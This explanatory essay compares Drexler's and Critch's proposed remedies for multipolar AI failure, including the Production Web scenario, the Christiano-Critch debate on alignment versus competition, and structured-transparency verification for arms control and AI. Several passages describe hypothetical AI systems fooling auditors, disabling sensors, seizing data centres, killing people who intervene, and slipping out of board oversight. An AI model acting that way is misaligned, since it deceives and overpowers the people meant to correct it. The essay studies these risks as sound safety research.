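# Governance remedies for multipolar failure in a world of AI services

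## AI services, production webs and failures that no single system causes

Multipolar failure is a catastrophe that results from the interaction of many powerful parties, with no single one in charge or to blame. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) call a future "multipolar" when it has several AI-equipped powers and "unipolar" when it has only one. Much of the older writing on AI catastrophe concerns the unipolar case, in which one machine far more capable than people pursues a goal of its own and nobody can stop it. In the multipolar case, people could lose control of the economy without any such machine, even if each AI system did more or less what its owner asked, because the firms that hand work to machines fastest take business from slower firms.

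Two researchers, Eric Drexler and Andrew Critch, have proposed remedies that approach the problem differently. Drexler built his reputation on atomically precise manufacturing, which means making products with every atom in a planned place. He was a senior research fellow at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and, by his own account in *About the Author*, now studies the geopolitical effects of advanced AI at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation. Critch is a mathematician by training and a former algorithmic trader. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him in its profile *Andrew Critch* as a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and chief executive of Encultured AI.

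### AI as a collection of services

In the 2010s, people who worried about advanced AI usually pictured an agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that could learn nearly any task, improve itself and act in the world to reach long-term goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a different model, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He started from what AI companies already sold, such as translation, speech recognition and internet search. Each is a service, meaning a bounded task that a system performs on request.

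The model's case for very high capability starts from the assumption that AI will eventually speed up and automate every human task. That would include the parts of AI research and development that people still do by hand. Progress in AI would then speed up further progress, through a research process made up of many separate tools (one searches for better network designs, another tests the results) rather than a single machine that rewrites itself. Such a process could produce new services on demand. Drexler treats the "comprehensive" in CAIS as equivalent to the "general" in AGI, because a collection of services that includes developing new services can keep widening its range.

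His main example is translation. A system would translate better with deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Acquiring money or preventing its operators from switching it off would not help it do that, so developers who optimise for quality and cost would tend to eliminate any effort spent on such things.

In this world, agents are products. A customer can order a system that drives a car, and a reckless customer could order a self-improving agent with open-ended goals. Drexler thinks somebody probably will build such an agent unless others actively prevent it, and he concedes that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. But he argues that if services already supply everything useful that such an agent could, people have much less incentive to build one.

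### Competition and cooperation in the 2019 model

Drexler saw risks in a world of AI services, and titled one section of his report "The AI-services model brings ample risks". His remarks on competition are scattered through the report and do not all support the same conclusion.

Drexler's reassuring arguments concern who makes decisions. He separates tactical decisions, where speed is critical, as in missile defence or financial trading, from strategic plans that extend over years. He accepts that competitors who refuse AI control at the tactical level may lose. At the strategic level he sees little pressure to give up control, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, from which a person can choose quickly if necessary. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody removes them.

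Drexler's argument is fair for generals and chief executives, but it covers less of economic life than it may seem to. Most of what a firm does is make small decisions about whom to buy from, what price to quote and which job to run next, and these are mainly tactical by his distinction. A board could keep all its strategic powers and still preside over a company whose workings no person understands. His argument about oversight is similarly limited. He argues that people can guide and monitor basic AI research from outside without slowing it down, but he expressly sets aside the development of applications that act on the world, which include the software that runs a company.

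Drexler also expects competition for customers to favour systems that tell people what they like to hear: "Advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful". New services will disrupt employment and business models, and he notes that both the disruptors and the disrupted may have legitimate interests, which makes the remedy a political and legal matter. He warns that services coupled together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and singles out systems built to maximise money as a particularly difficult problem.

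Drexler comes closest to Critch's concern when he discusses what he calls tropisms, by analogy with plants bending toward light. Philosophers of AI have long pointed out that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and improving one's technology, help with almost any long-term aim. A bounded service has no use for these goals, but a whole economy of services may still drift toward them, because services that prove useful stay in use and the rest disappear. Drexler describes the global economy as "a prototypical diffuse intelligent system" that already shows this drift. He is warning readers not to mistake the drift for will, while Critch is concerned with what it might do to people.

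On cooperation, the report deals mainly with security between hostile or mistrustful powers. It starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to others, who respond in kind. Systems described as defensive often have offensive uses, and deterrence depends on those uses. Drexler imagines a world that uses very capable AI to design defences, tests them in mock contests against simulated attackers, deploys them with ample resources before they are needed and monitors physical threats. He adds that dividing complementary AI capabilities among organisations could make them more transparent to one another and more interdependent. He leaves open whether the interests of powerful, risk-averse actors would align well enough to bring this about, and sets aside the "thorny" questions of what people would perceive and prefer.

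### Processes that continue whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or machine is the cause. Each story involves what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), which tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps.

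His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler tries to catch up. The people at the front choose the route and the people at the back follow, but who is at the front may change several times on the way, so the process is agnostic about which agent fills which role. Somebody who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that one person.

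Critch suspects that the same holds for some processes that lead toward AI catastrophe. Aligning or shutting down individual AI systems or companies would not stop these processes, and might even be harder than changing the structure in which the companies operate. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, argued in a comment posted as tkgilbert that people explaining a multipolar failure should look at roles such as producer and consumer, and at whether there are monopolies, unions or captured regulators, before looking at what a particular firm may do. Critch therefore sees preventing dangerous RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested parties produce a desired outcome. He does not treat RAAPs as agents, which he thinks would cause more confusion than it is worth, and he does not regard all of them as harmful.

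The restaurant example makes the remedy look a little better than it is. The walkers share a destination and can talk to one another, so one good argument may persuade them all to turn around. Competing firms have not agreed on a goal, and a firm that stops alone will mainly just lose customers.

### The Production Web

Critch's main story is the Production Web, a network of automated companies that trade mainly with one another and gradually stop serving or needing people. He uses it to illustrate a type of failure.

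1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies turn it into management software that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them.
2. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. Firms that do not automate heavily begin to fall behind, so the others feel strong pressure to follow.
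3. The most automated firms negotiate faster and close more deals, and they begin to trade among themselves in materials, construction, property and utilities. Together with robotic manufacturers they form a web that can operate with no input from outside. Within a few years most of them have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
4. Banks and regulators lose their grip. In one version the firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, which leave auditors little to follow. In another the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and prosper while stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance.
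5. Goods become abundant and very cheap. American competition law leans on the consumer welfare standard, which asks whether a company's conduct harms consumers, and a lawyer can hardly show harm when prices are falling and everyone is well supplied. Even the firms' own boards can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".
6. People finally agree that the companies are working toward ends incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere, well defended and bound up with basic needs, and nobody can stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

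Each company's objective is roughly to maximise production in its sector. More precisely, it is encoded in a large, opaque network of numerical parameters that developers tuned early in the software boom to yield good business results.

Critch wrote several versions of the story. In version 1a, software replaces managers first, and one of the automated firms later develops an assistant that can do engineering. In version 1b, coding assistants come first and automated managers follow. Version 1c also starts with automated management, but institutions resist through the automated banks and stricter reporting described in the fourth stage. In that version, some citizens ask their governments to shut down the production web, and the governments conclude that they could do so only through civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

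In Critch's account, all three versions end the same way because the altered details don't affect what drives the story. Management and engineering both become automated eventually, in either order. Banks may disappear or automate themselves, but either way people no longer manage the money. How and when governments fall behind doesn't matter either, as long as they eventually do. The shared ending, which Critch chose, depends heavily on this last condition, and the stories assume it without demonstrating it. Critch acknowledges that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because they find the market forces in the background realistic.

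### Competitive pressure as a control loop

A control loop is feedback that returns a process to its course. A thermostat, for instance, holds a room near its set temperature even when someone opens a window. Critch thinks a robust process probably has such a loop behind it, and in the Production Web story the loop is competitive pressure to produce. When one firm slows its automation, faster rivals take its customers, and the economy keeps automating. Faster and more powerful methods of production replace slower ones, which in the story include human beings, until the slower ones disappear.

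An observer who sees the loop can expect machines to replace people without knowing which jobs will go first. Seeing the loop also changes what counts as a remedy. People who attribute the disaster to the combined behaviour of many agents will want every agent to have strong preferences against pushing people aside, while those who attribute it to competitive pressure will want to reduce that pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch considers the two interventions complementary and arguably both necessary. Critics doubt that the failure would occur at all if each firm's AI systems faithfully served its owners.

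The loop may be less tight in practice than Critch's post assumes. One reviewer, who ranked the post among the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios, found its assumption of efficiency unconvincing because large economic actors can remain inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automated firms. The reviewer expected that further work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors, but they still affect how much time people would have, which may well vary by industry. Critch himself cites policy research showing that competition over safety standards has sometimes led to a race to the top or the middle rather than the bottom.

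He also imagines a much faster variant, 1d, in which the traders are programs that make deals and hold money on their own. There are dozens of them by day 60, nearly every major company does business with them by day 150, and construction of their own well-defended facilities begins within six months. Governments respond slowly, partly because the programs appear to be beneficial. One of them, for example, builds free houses.

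### Firms and states

The military counterpart is a story called Flash War. Two countries each build AI systems to monitor the other's weapons and commit themselves to all-out retaliation against any attack. Then one system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. The underlying process, deterring threats with threats, is the same whether the machines retaliate automatically or human officers act on a false report.

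Critch treats this as a secondary case, and his main scenario is about firms in markets. The strategic parts of Drexler's later work are mainly about rivalry between states. Much of *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together a series of 27 articles, is about what AI is and how people can organise and steer it, but its strategic argument concerns AI races, military competition and the security dilemma. Drexler looks for a way out in the prospect of vastly greater resources, arrangements that let rivals verify agreed facts without exposing their other secrets, and defences strong enough to make attack pointless. He hopes to reach the analysts and planners who advise governments.

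The two authors also see some of the same events differently. Drexler expects AI to break bottlenecks by replacing whole processes and "bypassing inflexible organizations entirely", and he counts this as a gain in what a society can build. In the Production Web, the slow organisations that firms bypass include the banks through which people could still follow what the companies were doing. Solving one author's problem would not solve the other's either. Two governments can negotiate inspections and a treaty to end their arms race, but the firms inside each country would still be under the same pressure to automate.

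## Would aligned AI systems make a separate remedy unnecessary?

Researchers call an AI system intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person or firm it works for wants. If intent alignment alone would prevent the Production Web, governments could concentrate on aligning each system and leave competition as it is, with no separate remedy for the pressure to automate.

Critch recommends two interventions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The agent-focused one concerns each system's preferences and requires slightly more than intent alignment, because an intent-aligned system objects to pushing people aside only if its owner does. The agent-agnostic one would reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, but he does not define "tolerable" there. Somebody would have to define it for each area of production, and also find out what the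 parties would need to see before they accepted a new mechanism as more cooperative than the old one.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, replied in the comments on Critch's post that the stories are dangerous only to the extent that the systems in them are misaligned. He accepted much of the mechanism, agreeing that competition would push firms to automate, trade with one another and produce about as efficiently as they could. But he argued that an aligned firm would do all of this too, and would then use its resources as its shareholders wished. In his view, competition may determine how much an economy produces and reinvests, but not what happens to the proceeds.

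In Critch's story, board members cannot tell whether their company is serving people or appeasing them. Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive would not explain the situation to them. Later in the story, food and oxygen run short while the factories still get electricity. He thought aligned systems would work as hard to secure food and oxygen for people as to secure electricity for factories.

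The objection depends on a further premise, that a firm can look after people without losing much of its competitive position. Otherwise, firms that dropped the expense would take over. Christiano illustrated the premise with an example in which owners reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one group reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share falls less, to 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69% of its original size.

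However, the result is sensitive to how much people consume. Christiano put the current global savings rate at 25%. In the same simple model, a group that saved 25% while everyone else saved 99% would become about ten times richer, but its share of the economy would shrink to roughly a thousandth of its former size. People that rich could presumably save far more, so Christiano's premise is plausible for survival, but it is less secure for influence. A group with a thousandth of its former share would live well only while others respected its property and did not bid up land and energy prices beyond what it could afford.

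### Critch's replies

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that Christiano was treating it as something a system either has or lacks. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. A tiny shortfall in alignment could therefore become a large one over many decisions. The argument holds only if errors compound and nobody corrects them.

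His account of the automated boardroom explains why owners might stop correcting them:

1. The automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions still match what the members want.
2. The meetings make the company slow, and it loses ground to its rivals.
3. The board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this.
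4. Every board would like the others to stop doing the same, but they fail to strike a bargain. Critch suggests that competition law may be one obstacle.

Christiano did not consider such a system aligned. To him, a system that does good things only when someone can check, while understanding that its actions will lead to its owners' deaths, is a central example of misalignment. Another commenter suspected the two men were imagining different kinds of meeting. If a small team can do the check in a couple of days, a system that drifts without it was only slightly misaligned to begin with. If the check takes a large fraction of the human effort spent on training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

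Critch also tried to show how firms indifferent to human values could win even if two rival societies both wanted to preserve those values. In his scenario, a business culture devoted to efficiency and power develops in one society, too gradually to alarm its leaders. The society becomes more productive, so its rival copies the culture, and the production-minded parts of both then cooperate better with each other than the two societies do. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He saw no reason for competition to favour sharing, because an American manufacturer that freely shared its know-how with Chinese competitors would lose out to one that charged for it. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But firms with humane owners could make the same bargain, so this part of his case remains weak.

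He was more persuasive when he predicted that companies would start using a system once it was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage, which is a lower standard than a safe world economy would require. Christiano made a similar concession. He wrote that many customers would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appear to do a good job and perform well in audits, so commercial incentives may not produce a safe level of alignment. The two positions are compatible if competition causes harm by putting poorly aligned systems in charge. In that case, better alignment would prevent the catastrophe, but competition would be one of the main obstacles to achieving it.

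### Could aligned advisers solve the rest?

Another participant argued that governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for more than $40 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and China for more than $14 trillion. He argued that these powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders, who would be few enough to negotiate with each other and could afford the cost of caution. He added that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone blocked them. Critch was less confident. His personal estimate was a 10% or greater chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century by gradually giving up control over their technology, and about a 3% chance at most of a takeover by a single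 power.

Faithful AI advisers can also be wrong. One commenter rewrote Critch's Flash War so that military AI systems recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, because they are bad at this kind of bargaining and do not know it. The reply was that leaders would be unlikely to delegate so much to such incompetent systems, and that an AI powerful enough for the job should be able to forecast the danger. This is reasonable, but assumes leaders can tell which jobs their systems are good at.

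Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested that people with aligned systems could ask them to design the cooperative mechanisms. But companies and states are already competing while they build the systems that are supposed to help them stop. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a 2024 post, shows how much can remain to be done after alignment is solved. Its author hopes that the first people to hold an aligned superhuman system will declare a worldwide moratorium on building others, use the system to enforce it, and share the benefits broadly. Aligned AI might make such an agreement easier to enforce, but its owners would still have to want the agreement.

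### Christiano's own failure story

Critch's post reminded Christiano to publish a story he had written some months before, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In the story, AI systems come to run factories, investments and weapons design, and people who can no longer follow the systems' reasoning judge them by results. Some of the early systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as reports from the city look fine.

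People respond sensibly by installing more sensors, auditing the auditors and penalising a system whenever a fraud later comes to light. This works for a time, but it teaches the systems to make sure nothing ever looks wrong. Eventually machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres and replace their data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anybody who tries to intervene.

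Christiano says that every machine in the story is misaligned, because each one looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, regardless of whether people actually get what they want. Competition still matters. At first people can shut the new factories down, but no country can do so alone without accepting military irrelevance. The story was not Christiano's main forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he thought it would be much less frightening if events moved more slowly, since people would have time to solve the problems.

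Rohin Shah reviewed both stories for his newsletter on alignment research and found them quite similar, though one presents the disaster as a failure of coordination and the other as a failure of intent alignment. He thought either story would be hard to believe if one of these failures were removed or greatly reduced. Critch agreed. Shah guessed that an additional technical researcher would do more good working on alignment, though he thought it mattered more which problem interested the person.

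If Shah is right, people need to succeed at only one of the two, which is a reason to work on both as long as nobody knows which will succeed. Christiano also doesn't think alignment is all that matters. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He called this a minority of humanity's total failure to reach its potential.

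### Agency and inefficient markets

A reviewer of Critch's post objected that the largest risks do concern agency, meaning systems that pursue goals of their own, and that the post encourages people to work on the wrong problems. The objection is strong when applied to the endings of the post's stories, because it is hard to see how the last breathable air could disappear without some system that foresaw this and carried on. But competition influences which agents companies build and how long they leave them unsupervised, so people who worry mainly about agency still have a reason to care about competition.

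The other objection is that real markets do not reliably reward efficiency. Critch's stories are still possible in fairly inefficient markets, because a new automated company can take customers from a sluggish rival even if the rival needs twenty years to fail. Inefficiency then delays the process without reversing it. This reply is weaker where the law protects slow firms, as it may with licensed banks, or where slow firms own something newcomers need, such as land. Slack in the market also supports Christiano's position, because firms that can survive wasting money can also keep their board meetings. Neither Critch nor the reviewer estimated how long the slack would last.

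### Ten aligned firms

An example with invented figures shows which harms alignment removes and which it leaves. Ten firms run automated factories along a river. Each firm's AI systems are fully aligned with its owners, and most people in the valley own no shares. Every factory can use a clean process or a cheap one that saves its firm $3 million a year.

Alignment removes the harms that puzzled Christiano. Aligned systems don't keep profits from the owners or expand production for its own sake, and they would warn the owners if the firms were about to make the valley uninhabitable.

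Now suppose the cheap process produces smoke, and the smoke from each factory costs each of the ten groups of owners $0.5 million a year. A firm that adopts the process gains $3 million, and its owners bear only $0.5 million of the damage, so a system that serves those owners alone will recommend it. If all ten firms adopt it, each group gains $3 million and loses $5 million. All the owners would do better under an agreement not to use the process, and their systems could draft one quickly. But each firm could still gain its owners a net $2.5 million by secretly breaking the agreement.

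Suppose instead that the cheap process pollutes the water downstream. The pollution costs the owners nothing, but each factory does $5 million of damage a year to people who own no shares. Together the ten firms save $30 million a year and do $50 million of damage. They won't bargain among themselves to end this, because they all profit, and AI systems that serve them more faithfully will only run the polluting process more competently. The people downstream could in principle pay the firms to stop, but they would need at least $30 million a year and some way of acting together, and they may already have lost their wages to automation.

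The owners might care about their neighbours. A commenter on Critch's post observed that maximising a company's share price is not the same as benefiting its shareholders, since a company can raise its share price while poisoning them. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) make a related argument about shareholders who care about other people. They argue that where a company cannot fully separate the harm it does from the way it produces, its managers should follow the investors' preferences, and that votes on company policy are one way to learn them. In the example, owners who valued a dollar of their neighbours' losses at more than 60 cents of their own money would vote for the clean process.

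Shareholders do sometimes vote this way. In later work, Hart and Zingales report that 81% of DuPont's shareholders voted in 2021 for a proposal on disclosing plastic pollution and assessing the company's policies against it. At ExxonMobil, 64% backed one on whether the company's lobbying fitted the goal of limiting global warming. But these were mainly requests for information, and a vote to accept higher costs would be harder to win and to sustain. If nine firms chose the clean process and customers bought on price, the tenth could undercut them and expand, and some of the pollution would move to its factory.

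None of this amounts to extinction, and Christiano's argument holds up well for people who own the firms. It is much weaker for everyone else, because they would depend on governments to protect them. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions stop needing people, doubt that governments would keep doing so.

### Four tests for a remedy

The example and the two stories suggest four questions to ask of any proposed remedy.

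1. **Does it change the pressure itself?** A charge of more than $3 million a year on every factory that used the cheap process would remove the reason for using it. Persuading one board would leave the other nine firms where they were.
2. **Does it survive one party's defection?** Nine clean firms cannot protect the river if the tenth is free to take their customers.
3. **Can others check compliance?** The owners' agreement about smoke is worth little if no firm can see which process the others are running. Christiano's story adds a harder case, in which the inspectors rely on instruments that the machines have learned to satisfy.
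4. **Does it act in time?** Critch's boards give up their meetings because the meetings are slow, and a rule that takes effect after the tenth firm has bought the other nine will find a different industry from the one it was written for.

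## Verification that reveals some facts and hides others

The owners of the ten river factories could agree to give up the cheap process, but each firm would want to check on the other nine without showing them its own suppliers, prices and plans. States that agree to limit a weapon face the same difficulty with higher stakes. Drexler proposes structured transparency, a set of technical and legal controls that reveal agreed facts to agreed parties and keep the rest hidden. He describes it in *Security without Dystopia* (2024), where he disputes the common view that people must accept either invasive surveillance or vulnerability.

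### Showing one fact without the others

Drexler draws on Trask, Bluemke and colleagues' *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), which credits him with the term "structured transparency". In one of its examples, a bomb-sniffing dog can show guards that a bag is safe without revealing its contents. By contrast, a customer who uses a driving licence to prove her age at a bar has to show everything else on the card too, because nobody would trust a date of birth cut out of it. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. They add that no technical limit stops someone with a copy of the data from misusing it, and that an inspector who looks at everything on other people's behalf is one more party who could misuse it.

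They break structured transparency into five components. Suppose an auditor wants to run a fraud test on a firm's accounts.

- Input privacy means that the test runs without her seeing the accounts.
- Output privacy means that she cannot work backwards from the result to the accounts.
- Input verification shows her that these are the firm's real accounts.
- Output verification shows her that the agreed test really ran.
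- Flow governance settles who may change the test, and who has to consent.

Cryptographers have at least partial tools for each. Secure multi-party computation, for instance, lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. In theory, some of these methods can handle any calculation, though they need a lot of computing power or message traffic. Trask and colleagues point out that the tools will enforce a harmful arrangement just as effectively as a good one.

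### Drexler's six tools

The simplest tool in Drexler's essay is redaction, which removes names and other identifying details before anyone analyses the data. Health agencies can count cases of a disease this way. A more advanced version would provide evidence that someone had done a certain thing but keep their identity locked until an official got permission to see it. Redaction is weak on its own, because an analyst with enough other data can sometimes identify the people.

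Two further tools restrict the questions investigators can ask. Rate control limits the number of queries, so an agency can pursue a few suspects but cannot watch a whole city. Query filters limit the type of query. A filter might let an investigator ask whether a suspect has bought a certain chemical but refuse a request for the names of everyone at a political meeting.

A verification system can limit access to records by their age. It may open recent records to deal with an active threat and seal older ones, or withhold recent records and release them later. For example, a navy might let inspectors learn where its submarines were last year, but not where they are today.

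In pattern discovery, an AI system inside a secure boundary reads the raw data, follows any clue it finds and reports only certain results through a filtered channel. People outside never see most of what led to the report. Revocable permissions let overseers cut off access after an abuse or widen it when evidence of a threat appears. Engineers can divide an encryption key among several parties so that a sensitive step requires all or most of them to agree.

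Many institutions already use parts of this. Census offices restrict the number and type of queries that researchers can run, and banks search transaction data for patterns of fraud. Drexler's proposal is to combine the tools deliberately, and he sketches a system for detecting plans for hijackings, bombings or biological attacks:

1. AI systems inside an information-security boundary get access to rich sources of data.
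2. They may follow any clue, but can report only specific signs of a threat.
3. Human investigators can then ask questions about that case and no others.
4. Both the number and the scope of their questions are limited.
5. Substantial evidence of a serious threat unlocks broader information, much as a court may grant a subpoena.
6. Decision makers receive the relevant findings and choose whether to act.

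The sketch depends heavily on the AI's false alarm rate. In a country of 50 million people with 50 plotters, a system that flags one innocent person in a thousand would send investigators about 50,000 false leads. Investigators would either exhaust their query budget at once or demand one so large that it no longer prevented mass surveillance. With one error per million people, there would be about 50 false leads, and the design could work. Drexler doesn't give an error rate, but he says that problems of complexity, reliability and trust grow with the size of the system. He thinks openness about how engineers design, build and run the system could help establish trust.

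### What became of the arms-control precedents

Drexler also wants rival states to use structured transparency, and offers three precedents. By his account, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other fly surveillance aircraft over military sites, inspect missile bases and factories, and photograph missile silos from space. In each case, both sides limited what the other could see, for example by restricting the aircraft's cameras or the number of inspections.

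His account of the flights needs correcting. It fits the Treaty on Open Skies, but Russia, the United States, Canada and a large group of European and former Soviet states signed that treaty in March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union dissolved. It took effect only in 2002. The Soviet government had refused such flights when President Eisenhower proposed them in 1955. The treaty is therefore evidence of what former enemies can arrange when relations are good. The United States left it in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021.

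Inspections are a better precedent, since the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave American and Soviet inspectors access to each other's missile sites, but they have not lasted either. The INF Treaty ended in 2019. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020 under New START, then the remaining American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

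In Drexler's domestic design, overseers revoke an investigator's access when the investigator abuses it. Between states, the inspected party can also revoke access, and it is likely to do so when relations are worst and the other side most needs reassurance. Satellites can still photograph missile silos after that, because the country that flies them doesn't need permission.

### Why inspection can make a state less safe

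In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let rivals inspect wherever they like because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it. Political scientists usually explain the rarity of arms control by the fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could remove this fear by allowing such inspections.

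In their model, state A monitors state B, which may secretly arm. An attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ in any one period. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which rises when B admits inspectors. B has a reason to keep a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

where δ is the weight that the parties give to the next period relative to the present one, S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

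Faster arming can increase the share of failed attempts that A must detect. In a hypothetical case where δ = 0.99, S = 20, k = 1 and G = 60, A must detect at least 17% of them if an attempt has a 10% chance of success per period, and at least 44% if the chance is 20%.

More inspection raises τ, so B could always meet this condition by opening up far enough. But openness also has an upper limit in the model, because what A learns must not improve its prospects in a conflict so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If A needs more inspection than this limit allows, the two sides cannot agree. If inspection exposed nothing of military value, there would be no limit, and in the model the two sides would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

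Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage.

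### When structured transparency escapes the trade-off

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on what other secrets lie near the thing a treaty limits. Structured transparency can help. If both sides know where a facility is, a restricted sensor or an encrypted test can reveal one agreed fact about it without exposing nearby secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, each secret protected this way increases the amount of openness a state can accept.

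The severity also depends on how easily a state can hide the activity. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for bombs, which requires a few large, slow plants, with a ban on making that material into weapons, which a state could disguise at a military base as tests of conventional explosives. Inspectors will not find an undeclared workshop by running encrypted tests on declared records. They have to search for it, often at military sites, and nobody can predict what else they will see.

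Mark Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, describes another problem, which affects even declared sites. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. A series of harmless answers about chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the other side combined them with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI might extract from answers its rival has stored. Better analysis can therefore make cheating easier to detect but also make states less willing to accept monitoring.

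Daley would require "filterability", meaning that the inspected party can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls it conjecture whether anyone could achieve this for advanced AI against a hostile state. Engineers also could not settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

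### What states can verify about AI

The fullest assessment for AI is Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres and that armed forces will use AI for secret work. Under those assumptions, states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project. They could also verify the sharing of knowledge or chips, if the sender accepted the risk of misuse. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues think five years of serious effort would make this possible. Verification for AI-enabled weapons is "very limited" today, and they expect it would still be limited after those five years.

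Their scheme for data centres comes close to what Drexler describes:

1. As a data centre works, it produces cryptographic commitments. Each is a short string that fixes a piece of data, such as a model or a training program, without revealing it.
2. The operator later sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both states have helped to build and inspect.
3. Machines there confirm that the data match the earlier commitments.
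4. They run tests on the data, including secret tests that the operator has not seen.
5. Only the results leave the building.

The commitments could come from confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that lets a chip prove which program it ran and process data that the chip's owner cannot read. They could also come from new devices attached to the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design and install these devices in as little as several months, but that new mechanisms built into the chips would take several years. One difficulty is that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

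More recent work develops some of the parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a network device that records a cluster's traffic for later checks, but leaves the problem of undeclared computers to other work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the available mechanisms by technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which may well be the larger obstacle.

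| Mechanism | What it can show | What it exposes or misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | Large data centres and their power supply | Cannot reliably show what the chips compute | In use |
| Timing of chip replies | Roughly where a chip is | Misses what the chip is doing | Possible with existing technology |
| Confidential computing | That a certain program ran on certain data | Fails if an attacker breaks into the chip | On some leading chips |
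| Network recorders | What enters and leaves a declared cluster | Misses undeclared clusters | Design stage |
| Neutral data centre | Whether a model or training run passes agreed tests | A breach could expose both sides' secrets | Needs years of work |
| Inspectors on site | Which chips are there and how people use them | Exposes staff, layout and nearby work | Quick to arrange |

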